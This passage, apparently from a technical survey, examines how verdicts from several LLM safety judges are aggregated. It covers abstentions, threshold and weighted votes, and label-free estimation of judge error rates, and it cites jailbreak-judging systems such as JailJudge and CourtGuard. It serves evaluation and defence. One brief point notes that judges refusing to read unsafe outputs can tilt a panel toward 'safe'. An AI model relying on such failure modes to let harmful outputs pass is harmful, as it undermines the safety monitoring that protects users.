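When the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", the problem is that one judge can veto the others. Suppose two judges each put 0.99 on "unsafe" and 0.01 on "safe", and a third puts everything on "safe". The combined belief in "unsafe" is zero, because the rule multiplies the judges' beliefs and the third judge's belief in "unsafe" is zero. Adding more judges like the first two would not change this. Discounting each judge by 10% raises the combined belief in "unsafe" to 0.89. If two judges are completely certain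 of opposite verdicts, *K* is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the rule gives no answer.

In 1987, Ronald Yager proposed a different repair, adding the conflict to "either" instead of discarding it. This avoids the false certainty, but in the earlier case of two judges at 0.9 it would put 0.82 on "either" and make a sharply divided panel look almost silent. Discounting and publishing *K* are better for a safety evaluator who wants to distinguish silent panels from divided ones.

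### JailJudge and CourtGuard

JailJudge, a 2024 system from Liu and colleagues, applies Dempster's rule to safety judges. Several language-model agents score whether an attack has succeeded. The system converts each score into degrees of belief in success, failure and "either", and uses the rule to combine them across agents. Other agents then vote on the assessment and produce the final verdict.

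In 2026 JailJudge served as a baseline for a newer system. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, have one agent argue that an output is harmful and another defend it, both with reference to written policies, before a third agent decides. They compared several methods on eight sets of test items, and on a separate collection of responses to nine kinds of prompts, mostly attacks, which three people had labeled. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B as the underlying model, the results were:

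| Method | Accuracy, eight test sets | Accuracy, human-labeled collection | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that reasons first | 85% | 78.8% | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Several agents voting | 86% | 78.1% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| JailJudge's agents | 86% | 91.9% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| CourtGuard, one round of debate | 86% | 91.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The last two columns refer to the human-labeled collection. JailJudge beat simple voting there by almost 14 percentage points, but it had no advantage on the eight test sets, and with Llama-3-70B as the underlying model it was five points worse on them. JailJudge also differs from simple voting in other ways, including its extra agents, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Dempster's rule caused the gain. We also can't conclude from the gain that an evaluator needs a panel, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a single model, also reached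 91.9%, although its instructions followed the same policy that the human annotators used.

On the human-labeled collection, CourtGuard misses fewer than half as many unsafe outputs as JailJudge but raises more false alarms, so neither is clearly better.

CourtGuard's borderline verdict can hide a disagreement between the two scores behind it. The deciding agent scores an output from 1 to 3 for how seriously it breaks the rules, and from 1 to 3 for how much practical harm it could do. Suleymanov and colleagues call a total of 2 or 3 safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. An output can reach 4 with a moderate score on both, or with a 3 for breaking the rules and a 1 for harm, which means it clearly breaks a rule but would probably hurt nobody. Publishing both scores alongside the verdict would let readers distinguish these cases.

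## Majority and threshold votes with abstentions

Under the OR rule, one "unsafe" verdict decides the result, and under AND, one "safe" verdict does. A threshold vote, usually called *k*-of-*n* voting, returns "unsafe" if at least *t* of the panel's *n* judges do. OR and AND are the two extremes, 1-of-*n* and *n*-of-*n*. A majority of three judges is 2-of-3, which lets two judges overrule a third that is wrong. The threshold fully specifies the rule only when every verdict is definite. If some are unknown, two evaluators can both take "a majority vote" on the same verdicts and get different results, because one requires a majority of all the judges and the other a majority of those that answered.

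### Four ways to count an abstention

An abstention here is any "unknown" verdict, whatever its cause. There are four common treatments:

- Absolute majority: the panel returns "unsafe" if more than half of all its judges do, and "safe" otherwise.
- Relative majority: only definite verdicts count. The side with more of them wins, and a tie gives "unknown".
- Relative majority with a quorum: the same, except that the panel returns "unknown" if too few judges answered.
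- Filled-in reading: the evaluator tries every way of filling in the missing verdicts, as in Kleene's logic, and the panel's verdict is definite only if the majority comes out the same each time.

| Verdicts | Absolute | Relative | Relative, quorum of two | Relative, quorum of three | Filled-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe, unsafe, unknown | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unknown | unsafe |
| unsafe, unknown, safe | safe | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
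| unsafe, unknown, unknown | safe | unsafe | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The rules differ most in the last row, where one judge answers "unsafe" and the other two abstain. A relative majority returns "unsafe" based on that one vote. An absolute majority returns "safe", although no judge gave that answer. The filled-in reading returns "unknown", because the two missing votes could still produce a majority for either "safe" or "unsafe".

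With three judges, a quorum of two always gives the same result as the filled-in reading, but the two can differ on larger panels. Suppose five judges return "unsafe", "unsafe", "safe", "unknown" and "unknown", and the quorum is three. Three judges have answered, so the quorum is met and "unsafe" wins by two votes to one. The filled-in verdict is "unknown", because "safe" would win by three votes to two if both missing judges returned "safe".

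Under an absolute majority rule, an abstention counts as a vote against the proposition. Abstentions therefore count towards "safe" if the program flags only outputs that a majority of judges call unsafe, and towards "unsafe" if it flags every output that a majority does not call safe. On the example panel, switching from the first rule to the second raises the share of unsafe outputs flagged from 78.4% to 97.2%, and the share of safe outputs flagged from 0.7% to 2.8%.

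Published evaluations handle abstentions differently. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, records the verdict as "Undefined" unless two of three judges agree, which matches the filled-in reading. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses five judge prompts to decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, and leaves the label undefined if any of the five gives no usable verdict. This full quorum is stricter than necessary, because if four judges return "eligible" and the fifth crashes, no verdict from the fifth could have changed the majority.

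The filled-in reading also has a weakness, because it lets two definite verdicts outvote an "unknown" that a judge had good reason to give. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies judges that return a one-sided verdict on a factual claim when the evidence conflicts. In almost half of the panel's one-sided verdicts on such claims, one judge had answered "conflicting" and the other two judges had outvoted it. A rule that gives a definite verdict only if no judge answers "conflicting" recognized 89.3% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67.0%, compared with 78.0% for the direct baseline. Outvoting an "unknown" therefore makes more sense when a crash caused it than when the judge found a real conflict.

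### The 2-of-3 vote on the example panel

For any threshold *t*, the filled-in panel returns "unsafe" if at least *t* of the *n* judges do, "safe" if at least *n* − *t* + 1 do, and "unknown" otherwise. Sorting the verdicts from highest to lowest and taking the one in position *t* gives the same result. For 2-of-3, this is the median. A program can also compute 2-of-3 with Kleene's tables as "(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3)", where each number stands for a judge's verdict.

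The median also works for graded scores. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result much. It excludes a judge made by the same company as the tested model and averages the remaining two scores, because two judges that disagree have no majority.

If each of *n* independent judges says "unsafe" with probability *u* and "safe" with probability *s*, then

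P(panel returns "unsafe") = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *u*ʲ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *t* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* judges out of *n*. The probability of "safe" has the same form, with *s* in place of *u* and the sum starting at *n* − *t* + 1. On a truly unsafe output, two or more judges of the example panel say "unsafe" with probability 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 + 0.70³ = 0.784, and two or more say "safe" with probability 0.028. That leaves 0.188 for "unknown".

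| True state | Rule | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | One judge | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Unsafe | Absolute majority | 0.784 | 0 | 0.216 |
| Unsafe | Relative majority | 0.868 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Unsafe | Filled-in, or quorum of two | 0.784 | 0.188 | 0.028 |
| Unsafe | Quorum of three | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.022 |
| Safe | One judge | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| Safe | Absolute majority | 0.007 | 0 | 0.993 |
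| Safe | Relative majority | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.979 |
| Safe | Filled-in, or quorum of two | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.972 |
| Safe | Quorum of three | 0.007 | 0.143 | 0.851 |

The absolute majority and the filled-in reading flag the same outputs but treat the rest differently. The absolute majority records 21.6% of unsafe outputs as safe, while the filled-in reading records 2.8% as safe and leaves 18.8% undecided. If 5% of the tested outputs are unsafe, about 32% of the undecided outputs are unsafe.

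The relative majority is best at catching unsafe outputs. It flags the same outputs as a rule that counts "unknown" as one half and flags any average above 0.5. Its advantage over the filled-in reading comes entirely from panels with one "unsafe" and two unknowns. At a base rate of 5%, about 92% of those outputs are unsafe, but only because the invented judges abstain four times as often on unsafe outputs as on safe ones. If two judges on a real panel had crashed for unrelated reasons, the result would depend on the third judge alone.

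### May's theorem

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. The proof is in May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. As Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, explains, each voter chooses between two options by voting 1 or −1, or votes 0 if indifferent. The group's decision is also 1, 0 or −1. Simple majority compares the number of 1s with the number of −1s and ignores the 0s, so it is the relative majority defined above. In terms of a safety panel, the conditions are:

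1. Decisiveness. Every possible set of verdicts gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
2. Anonymity. It doesn't matter which judge gave which verdict. This rules out unequal weights.
3. Neutrality. If every judge's "safe" and "unsafe" are exchanged, the result is exchanged too.
4. Positive responsiveness. If the result is a tie or "unsafe", and one judge then moves towards "unsafe", the result becomes or stays "unsafe".

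The other treatments each violate at least one condition. An absolute majority isn't neutral, because when two judges return "unknown", the result is "safe" whether the third returns "safe" or "unsafe". The filled-in reading is neutral but not positively responsive. If all three judges crash and a rerun of one returns "unsafe", responsiveness requires an "unsafe" verdict, but the filled-in result is still "unknown".

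This is a weak objection to the filled-in reading. May's 0 stands for a voter who has considered both options and has no preference, so it is reasonable for one other vote to break the tie. A crashed judge has not evaluated either option, and the evaluator may prefer to wait for its verdict. Murakami's *Formal Structure of Majority Decision* (1966) later used three-valued logic to study a wider class of majority decisions, including representative systems.

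### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Neutrality, the requirement that a voting rule favor neither option, is hard to defend for a safety panel, though it makes sense in an election between two candidates. A miss may let a weapon recipe through, while a false alarm may only waste a reviewer's time, so an evaluator can have good reason to require less evidence for "unsafe" than for "safe".

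The best threshold also depends on the base rate. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting minimizes errors if the judges are independent, all equally accurate, and the two classes are equally likely. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that each judge is right with probability *p* on safe and unsafe outputs alike, and that abstentions carry no information. Each "unsafe" verdict then multiplies the odds that the output is unsafe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each "safe" verdict divides them by the same amount. Write *U* and *S* for the numbers of "unsafe" and "safe" verdicts, *b* for the base rate, *M* for the cost of a miss and *F* for the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the output has the lower expected cost if

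(*U* − *S*) × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) > log((1 − *b*)/*b*) + log(*F*/*M*)

With equal costs and a base rate of 50%, the right-hand side is zero and the rule is a simple majority. With three judges who are each right 90% of the time, and a base rate of 5%, the best rule changes with the costs:

| Cost of a miss | *U* − *S* must exceed | Best rule if all three judges answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 1.34 | 3-of-3 |
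| 10 times a false alarm | 0.29 | 2-of-3 |
| 200 times a false alarm | −1.07 | 1-of-3 |

Even if both kinds of error are equally bad, a two-to-one vote for "unsafe" isn't enough for that verdict, because unsafe outputs are rare and only 32% of the outputs with such a vote would be unsafe. The economist Bonifacio Llamazares studied rules between simple majority and unanimity, in which an option wins only if it leads by a minimum number of votes. The formula above also sets a required lead, but it can differ between the two verdicts.

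The best argument for neutrality is that it prevents a developer who reports on its own model from choosing a rule that favors "safe". Announcing the threshold before the test also prevents this, and it still allows the threshold to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. An evaluator could also hold a neutral vote and let whoever acts on the result weigh those harms. That works only if the evaluator passes on the individual verdicts, because "safe" alone doesn't show whether the vote was three to zero or two to one.

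### Condorcet's jury theorem when judges abstain

May's theorem is about fairness between voters and options. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave another argument for majority voting, that majorities tend to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two premises for this argument. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. If the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right then increases with that number and approaches 1.

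*Aggregating information by voting* points out that Condorcet's proof assumes everybody votes. If judges can abstain, the result depends on how the evaluator counts abstentions. On a very large panel of independent judges, the share who say "unsafe" will be close to *u* and the share who say "safe" close to *s*. For an unsafe output, a relative majority is therefore right if *u* is greater than *s*, while an absolute majority and the filled-in reading are right only if *u* is greater than one half.

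The example panel meets both requirements. With the filled-in reading, the share of unsafe outputs it flags rises from 78.4% with three judges to 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine. But suppose the judges are more hesitant, and answer "unsafe" on 45% of unsafe outputs, "unknown" on 45% and "safe" on 10%. With 101 of these judges, a relative majority flags nearly all unsafe outputs. An absolute majority and the filled-in reading each flag only about 16%, but the absolute majority calls the rest safe, while the filled-in reading leaves them unknown. Adding judges lowers the share that these two rules flag, even though the judges are right four and a half times as often as they are wrong.

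Abstention can help if the less reliable judges are the ones who abstain. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models agents that first practice on a series of tasks, learning after each one whether they were right. Each agent uses this record to compute the probability that it is right more than half the time, and votes on the final task only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Karge proves that the probability of a correct majority still approaches one as the group grows, provided that average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and that competent agents keep a minimum chance of voting.

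Karge also derives a lower bound on the probability of success for any group size, but it is very loose for small panels. For agents who are right 87.5% of the time and vote 80% of the time after nine practice rounds, the bound is 86% for 100 agents but only 6% for three. If three such agents voted independently, a relative majority would be right about 87% of the time. In the model, agents abstain because of their general record. A safety judge usually abstains because of something about the particular output, in which case the theorem doesn't directly apply.

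A more serious problem arises if judges on one side abstain more often than judges on the other. Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, note that the theorem assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote doesn't depend on which side a voter supports. They show that when voting has a cost, the better candidate can lose even if many people vote. For a safety panel, suppose that 60 of 100 judges would call an output unsafe, but 30 of them refuse to read it. "Safe" then wins a relative majority, by 40 votes to 30. Refusals like those of Claude Opus 4.8 in *BioFirewall* could have this effect.

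Judges that merely abstain more often on unsafe outputs are less of a problem. *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (2022) proves that a modern version of the theorem holds if and only if the uncertainty about how many people vote is independent of the truth. But those voters are strategic and consider when their own vote would change the result, which a judge that reads only the output doesn't do. The example panel's judges abstain more often on unsafe outputs, and a relative majority of them still improves as the panel grows.

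Condorcet's original premises are also doubtful for language models, even without abstentions. A judge can be reliable overall but usually wrong on a particular kind of item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B nine times on the same grading criteria for coding tasks. On the 19.8% of criteria where most of the nine runs were wrong, a single run was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of three runs was right 6.5% of the time. A majority of nine was never right, but only because of how the group was defined. Condorcet's formula predicts such a decline when a voter is right less than half the time.

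Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%. Kohli measures the loss with

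effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three judges with this correlation would be worth about 1.7. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, although these weren't safety verdicts.

### What engineers do when a sensor fails

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors use threshold votes to decide when to shut down. Several sensors measure the same quantity, and the plant stops if enough of them report danger. Failing to shut down when there is danger corresponds to a panel missing an unsafe output, and a needless shutdown corresponds to a false alarm. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (safety instrumented systems) gives figures for typical sensor arrangements. The last two columns show the same thresholds on the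 example panel.

| Rule | Sensors fail to act when needed | Needless shutdowns, if one sensor causes 1,000 | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 3.3% | 1,000 | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| 1-of-2 | 0.14% | 2,000 | 91.0% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-2 | 6.6% | 0.6 | 49.0% | 0.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.43% | 1.9 | 78.4% | 0.7% |

If one sensor in a 2-of-3 system breaks, the system can count it as reporting danger or as reporting no danger. Counting it as danger leaves a 1-of-2 system, in which an alarm from either remaining sensor stops the plant. The chance of failing to act drops to about a third of what it was, but needless shutdowns become about 1,000 times as frequent. Counting it as no danger leaves a 2-of-2 system. Needless shutdowns then fall to a third, but the system is about 15 times as likely to fail when needed.

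A safety evaluator has the same choice when a judge crashes. Recoding the missing verdict as "unsafe" leaves a 1-of-2 vote, which flags 91.0% of unsafe outputs and 9.8% of safe ones. Recoding it as "safe" leaves a 2-of-2 vote, which flags 49.0% of unsafe outputs and 0.3% of safe ones. The filled-in reading returns "unknown" whenever the two recodings lead to different verdicts. A shutdown system can't do this because it must either stop the plant or leave it running.

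The *Genius Modular Redundancy Flexible Triple Modular Redundant (TMR) System User's Manual* (1995) describes an industrial controller with a setting called the "Duplex State". If one of three inputs fails, the controller substitutes this preset value and continues the 2-of-3 vote. An evaluator can also write down a default for abstentions before the test starts, so that nobody chooses it after seeing the results.

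The default can also change over time. The B&WOG, a reactor owners' association, described reactors that shut down if two of four channels trip. Operators could bypass a faulty channel, which left a 2-of-3 vote. The US regulator, the NRC, wanted to limit the bypass to 48 hours, after which operators would have to set the channel to "tripped", so that one more alarm would stop the reactor. The owners argued that an indefinite bypass was safe. Evaluators could set a similar time limit, for example by retrying a crashed judge for a day before recoding its "unknown" verdict.

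Counting a failure as an alarm isn't always the cautious choice. The NRC described events in which one channel was already set to "tripped" when another failed, which could stop certain safety systems from working as intended. In another design, two of three channels depended on the same power supply, so one fault could disable both. Similarly, if two of three judges run on the same provider's servers, an outage would leave the panel with one judge.

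The opposite default can be dangerous in a less visible way. The Los Alamos National Laboratory standard *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) gives the example of a temperature sensor whose signal rises with the temperature. If the signal is lost, the controller registers a low temperature and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm does not sound. A program that stores a crashed judge's verdict as 0, the code for "safe", has the same flaw. The standard recommends sensors whose signal falls as the danger rises, so that a lost signal triggers the safe response.

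### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

Many safety policies have several criteria. Suppose an output is unsafe if its subject is dangerous and it is also detailed enough to act on. Three judges assess both criteria:

| | Dangerous subject? | Enough detail? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | safe |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | safe |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | unsafe |
| Majority | yes | yes | safe |

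If the panel votes on the verdict, it finds the output safe by two votes to one. If it votes on each criterion and then applies the policy, it finds that both criteria are met and the output is unsafe. Each judge has reasoned correctly, but the majority's answers contradict the policy. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in a court that has to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it.

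The conflict can be sharper if any one of several criteria is enough to make an output unsafe. Suppose there are three such criteria and each of three judges finds a different one met. All three judges call the output unsafe, but a two-to-one majority finds each criterion unmet, so voting on each criterion separately gives "safe".

In the two-criterion case, a missing answer turns the contradiction into a milder disagreement. With the filled-in reading and Kleene's AND, the results are:

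| Missing answer | Vote on criteria | Vote on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | unsafe | safe |
| Either of the two "no" answers | unsafe | unknown |
| Any of the four "yes" answers | unknown | safe |

For example, if judge 1 can't tell whether the output has enough detail, its verdict becomes unknown. The vote on verdicts is then unknown, safe and unsafe, which has no majority. But judges 2 and 3 still form a majority on detail, so the vote on criteria remains "unsafe". Whichever single answer is missing in this example, only one of the two methods still gives a definite verdict.

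The better method depends partly on what the judges are good at. Suppose each judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time, independently, and never abstains. If both criteria are truly met, a vote on criteria misses 5.5% of outputs and a vote on verdicts misses 9.5%. If only one is met, the vote on criteria raises false alarms on 2.7% of outputs, compared with 2.3% for the vote on verdicts. Voting on criteria also lets readers see why the panel reached its verdict. But a vote on verdicts may be better if judges recognize a harmful answer as a whole more reliably than they assess the separate criteria.

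List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always produce a complete and logically consistent set of answers if it accepts every rational combination of judgments, treats all judges alike, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A panel can avoid the problem by giving some questions priority, as a vote on criteria does, or by leaving some questions open. If it accepts only what all the judges accept, its answers are always consistent, but List and Pettit warn that it would rarely be able to act.

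Later results show that leaving questions open has limited benefits. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, examine sets of connected questions for which the only acceptable rule without abstentions is a dictatorship, where one judge decides everything. With abstentions, the acceptable rules are oligarchies, in which a fixed group of judges decides and any member can block a definite answer. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* reaches a similar conclusion for panels that may give incomplete answers. An oligarchy that treats all judges alike must include all of them, so it requires unanimity. On the example panel, unanimity would leave 65.6% of unsafe outputs and 27.1% of safe ones without a verdict.

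## Weighted votes and judges of unequal reliability

Majority and threshold votes count every judge equally. A weighted vote counts each verdict by how strongly it points to an unsafe output, so one reliable judge can outweigh two poor ones. "Unknown" also needs a weight, and the usual choice of zero is often wrong.

### Weights from Bayes' rule

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that an output is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Before any judge answers, the odds are *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. If the judges err independently, each verdict multiplies the odds by a ratio: how likely that verdict is on an unsafe output, divided by how likely it is on a safe one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

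score = log(*b*/(1 − *b*)) + Σ log(P(*v*ᵢ on unsafe outputs) / P(*v*ᵢ on safe outputs))

Here *v*ᵢ is judge *i*'s verdict, and each logarithm in the sum is the weight of that verdict. With natural logarithms, a score of *x* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a score of zero means 50%. The judges of the example panel have these weights:

| Verdict | On unsafe outputs | On safe outputs | Ratio | Weight |
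|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | +2.64 |
| Unknown | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | +1.39 |
| Safe | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/9 | −2.20 |

At a base rate of 5%, the score starts at −2.94. One judge's "unsafe" raises it to −0.31, a 42% chance of harm, and a second judge's "unsafe" raises it to +2.33, or 91%. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the evaluator should flag outputs with a score above zero. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to −2.30. An evaluator can also leave outputs undecided when their scores are close to the cutoff.

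### What an "unknown" is worth

In many voting schemes, an abstention adds zero. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), for example, labels the results of attacks with seven safety judges and divides the number of "harmful" votes by the number of judges that responded, so a missing verdict has no effect. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of an abstention is the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability of abstaining on unsafe outputs to its probability of abstaining on safe ones, so zero is correct only if the two probabilities are equal.

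For the example panel the ratio is 4. Suppose its judges return "unsafe", "unknown" and "safe". The score is about −1.1, which means a 25% chance of harm. If the "unknown" added zero, the score would be −2.50 and the chance only 8%. The difference grows with the number of unknowns:

| Verdicts | Chance of harm, "unknown" adds 1.39 | Chance of harm, "unknown" adds zero |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe, unsafe, unknown | 98% | 91% |
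| unsafe, unknown, unknown | 92% | 42% |
| unknown, unknown, unknown | 77% | 5% |
| unsafe, unknown, safe | 25% | 8% |
| unknown, unknown, safe | 9% | 0.6% |

Three unknowns make harm likely, although no judge has called the output unsafe. With zero weights, they leave the output at the base rate.

The correct weight also leads to better decisions. If misses and false alarms count equally, it raises the share of unsafe outputs flagged from 78.4% to 87.6%, and false alarms rise only from 0.7% to 0.8% of safe outputs. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the correct weight raises the share of unsafe outputs flagged from 86.8% to 96.0%. False alarms rise from 0.8% to 2.1%, but the expected loss still falls by about 45%.

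These gains depend on knowing why the judges abstain. Suppose 4% of all calls crash regardless of what the output contains. The example judges' other unknowns then occur on 16% of unsafe outputs and 1% of safe ones, so their weight is +2.77, slightly more than that of an "unsafe" verdict. The crashes have a weight of zero. An evaluator who records both as "unknown" and gives each a weight of +1.39 underrates the informative unknowns and treats every crash as evidence of harm. If a server outage then stopped all three judges, the panel would assign a 77% chance of harm to outputs that no judge had read.

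Refusals can also have very different weights. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues measured refusal rates on biological sequences, and those rates give a refusal by Claude Opus 4.8 a weight of +2.45 and one by Claude Sonnet 5 a weight of +0.79. Neither weight would apply to a test where the question triggers the refusal regardless of what the answer contains.

### Judges of unequal reliability

On a real panel each judge needs its own weights. The misses and false alarms that Wan and colleagues counted on 1,040 outputs give these:

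| Judge | Weight of "unsafe" | Weight of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | +3.84 | −2.75 |
| HarmBench classifier | +4.53 | −0.82 |
| OpenAI Moderation | +1.79 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | +4.61 | −1.67 |

The HarmBench classifier rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost half of the unsafe outputs, so its "unsafe" verdict is strong evidence and its "safe" verdict is weak evidence. A single weight per judge, such as its overall accuracy, can't represent this difference. Assuming independent errors, if the HarmBench classifier returns "unsafe" and OpenAI Moderation returns "safe", the chance of harm is about 77%. If the "safe" verdict comes from Llama Guard 3 instead, the chance is about 22%.

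These weights are rough because the data include only 48 unsafe outputs. One more miss by Llama Guard 3 would change the weight of its "safe" verdict from −2.75 to −2.46. The weights can also vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. If a judge's weights were estimated on violent content, its weights for financial advice may need to be much closer to zero.

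Unequal weights don't always change the result. Suppose that half the outputs are unsafe and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. One judge can then overrule two others only if its weight exceeds their combined weight. A judge that is right 95% of the time can overrule two that are right 75% of the time, but not two that are right 85% of the time.

### Learning the weights without labels

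Calculating these weights requires the judges' error rates, and measuring those normally requires human labels. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating error rates from the verdicts alone. This sounds impossible, but a simple case shows how it can work. Suppose that every judge always answers, errs independently, and is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂,

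2 × (share of outputs on which they agree) − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

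The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. If all three judges reversed every verdict, they would agree just as often. The evaluator therefore has to assume something more, usually that the judges do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method also handles judges that are better on one kind of output than on the other. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources*, describe it, the method assumes that votes are independent once the true label is known, and it uses an algorithm called expectation maximization. For a safety panel, the algorithm works like this:

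1. Guess how likely each output is to be unsafe, for instance from the share of judges that flagged it.
2. Treat the guesses as labels, and calculate the base rate and how often each judge returns each verdict on unsafe and safe outputs.
3. Use these rates as weights to recalculate the probability for each output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An evaluator can enter "unknown" as a third verdict in step 2. The method then estimates the weight of "unknown" along with the others instead of assuming it is zero.

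If three judges answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and their errors are independent, there is an exact solution for their accuracies. The frequencies of their eight possible vote patterns give seven independent equations for seven unknowns: the base rate and two accuracies for each judge. NTQR, a Python package for grading classifiers without an answer key, solves these equations in *The Exact, Algebraic Solution for Error Independent Binary Classifiers*. It finds two solutions, which are mirror images. In one of its simulations, the true share of the first label was 45% and all three classifiers were worse than chance overall. The mirror image put the share at 55% and made all three better than chance. An evaluator who made the usual assumption that classifiers are better than chance would have picked the wrong solution. This is a real risk with safety judges, since *A Coin Flip for Safety*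 found some of them close to chance on difficult outputs.

Estimating many error rates also takes a lot of data. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining judges' numerical ratings, models each judge's reliability and how the rated qualities are related. Dawid–Skene needed several times as many items to match its accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods held. *AGORA*'s advantage over a plain average grew with the differences in reliability between judges, so it helps less when judges are similarly reliable.

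### Labeling functions, which may abstain

Machine-learning researchers extended Dawid and Skene's idea to avoid labeling training data by hand. In data programming, experts write short programs, called labeling functions, that each either label an item or abstain. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a function that looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease in a medical sentence. The function labels the chemical as a cause of the disease if the chemical comes first, labels it as not a cause if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

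Snorkel estimates each labeling function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. Its model has one term for whether a function votes and another for whether its vote is correct. The first term doesn't depend on the true label, so the model assumes abstentions are equally common on both classes and gives them zero weight.

That assumption fails for a judge that can only flag an output or abstain, such as a filter that searches for weapon recipes. Suppose the filter flags 60% of unsafe outputs and 2% of safe ones. A flag then has a weight of +3.40, and an abstention has a weight of −0.90. At a base rate of 5%, if three independent filters like this all abstain, the chance that the output is unsafe falls to 0.4%. If abstentions added zero, the chance would stay at 5%, and the panel could never lower it.

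Two later papers deal with judges of this kind. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) estimates a separate accuracy for each label, which added 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on average in its experiments. Zhang and colleagues assume only that an additional flag never makes an item less likely to be positive. An output that judges 1 and 2 flag should score at least as high as one that only judge 1 flags, but the method doesn't rank it against an output that only judge 3 flags. On ten datasets, the method ranked a random positive item above a random negative one 66% of the time on average, compared with 60% for majority voting, 52% for Dawid–Skene and 50% for chance. Zhang and colleagues had to recode every abstention as a negative vote to use the older methods.

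Abstaining can improve the final labels even if it removes votes. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, generated about 60 labeling functions for each of the three datasets below, including keyword rules and small classifiers. They compared a version in which the functions had to answer with one in which they could abstain when unsure. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

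| Dataset | Labels, must answer | Labels, may abstain | Model trained on them, must answer | Model trained on them, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| News topics | 0.817 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| Financial comments | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.596 | 0.617 |

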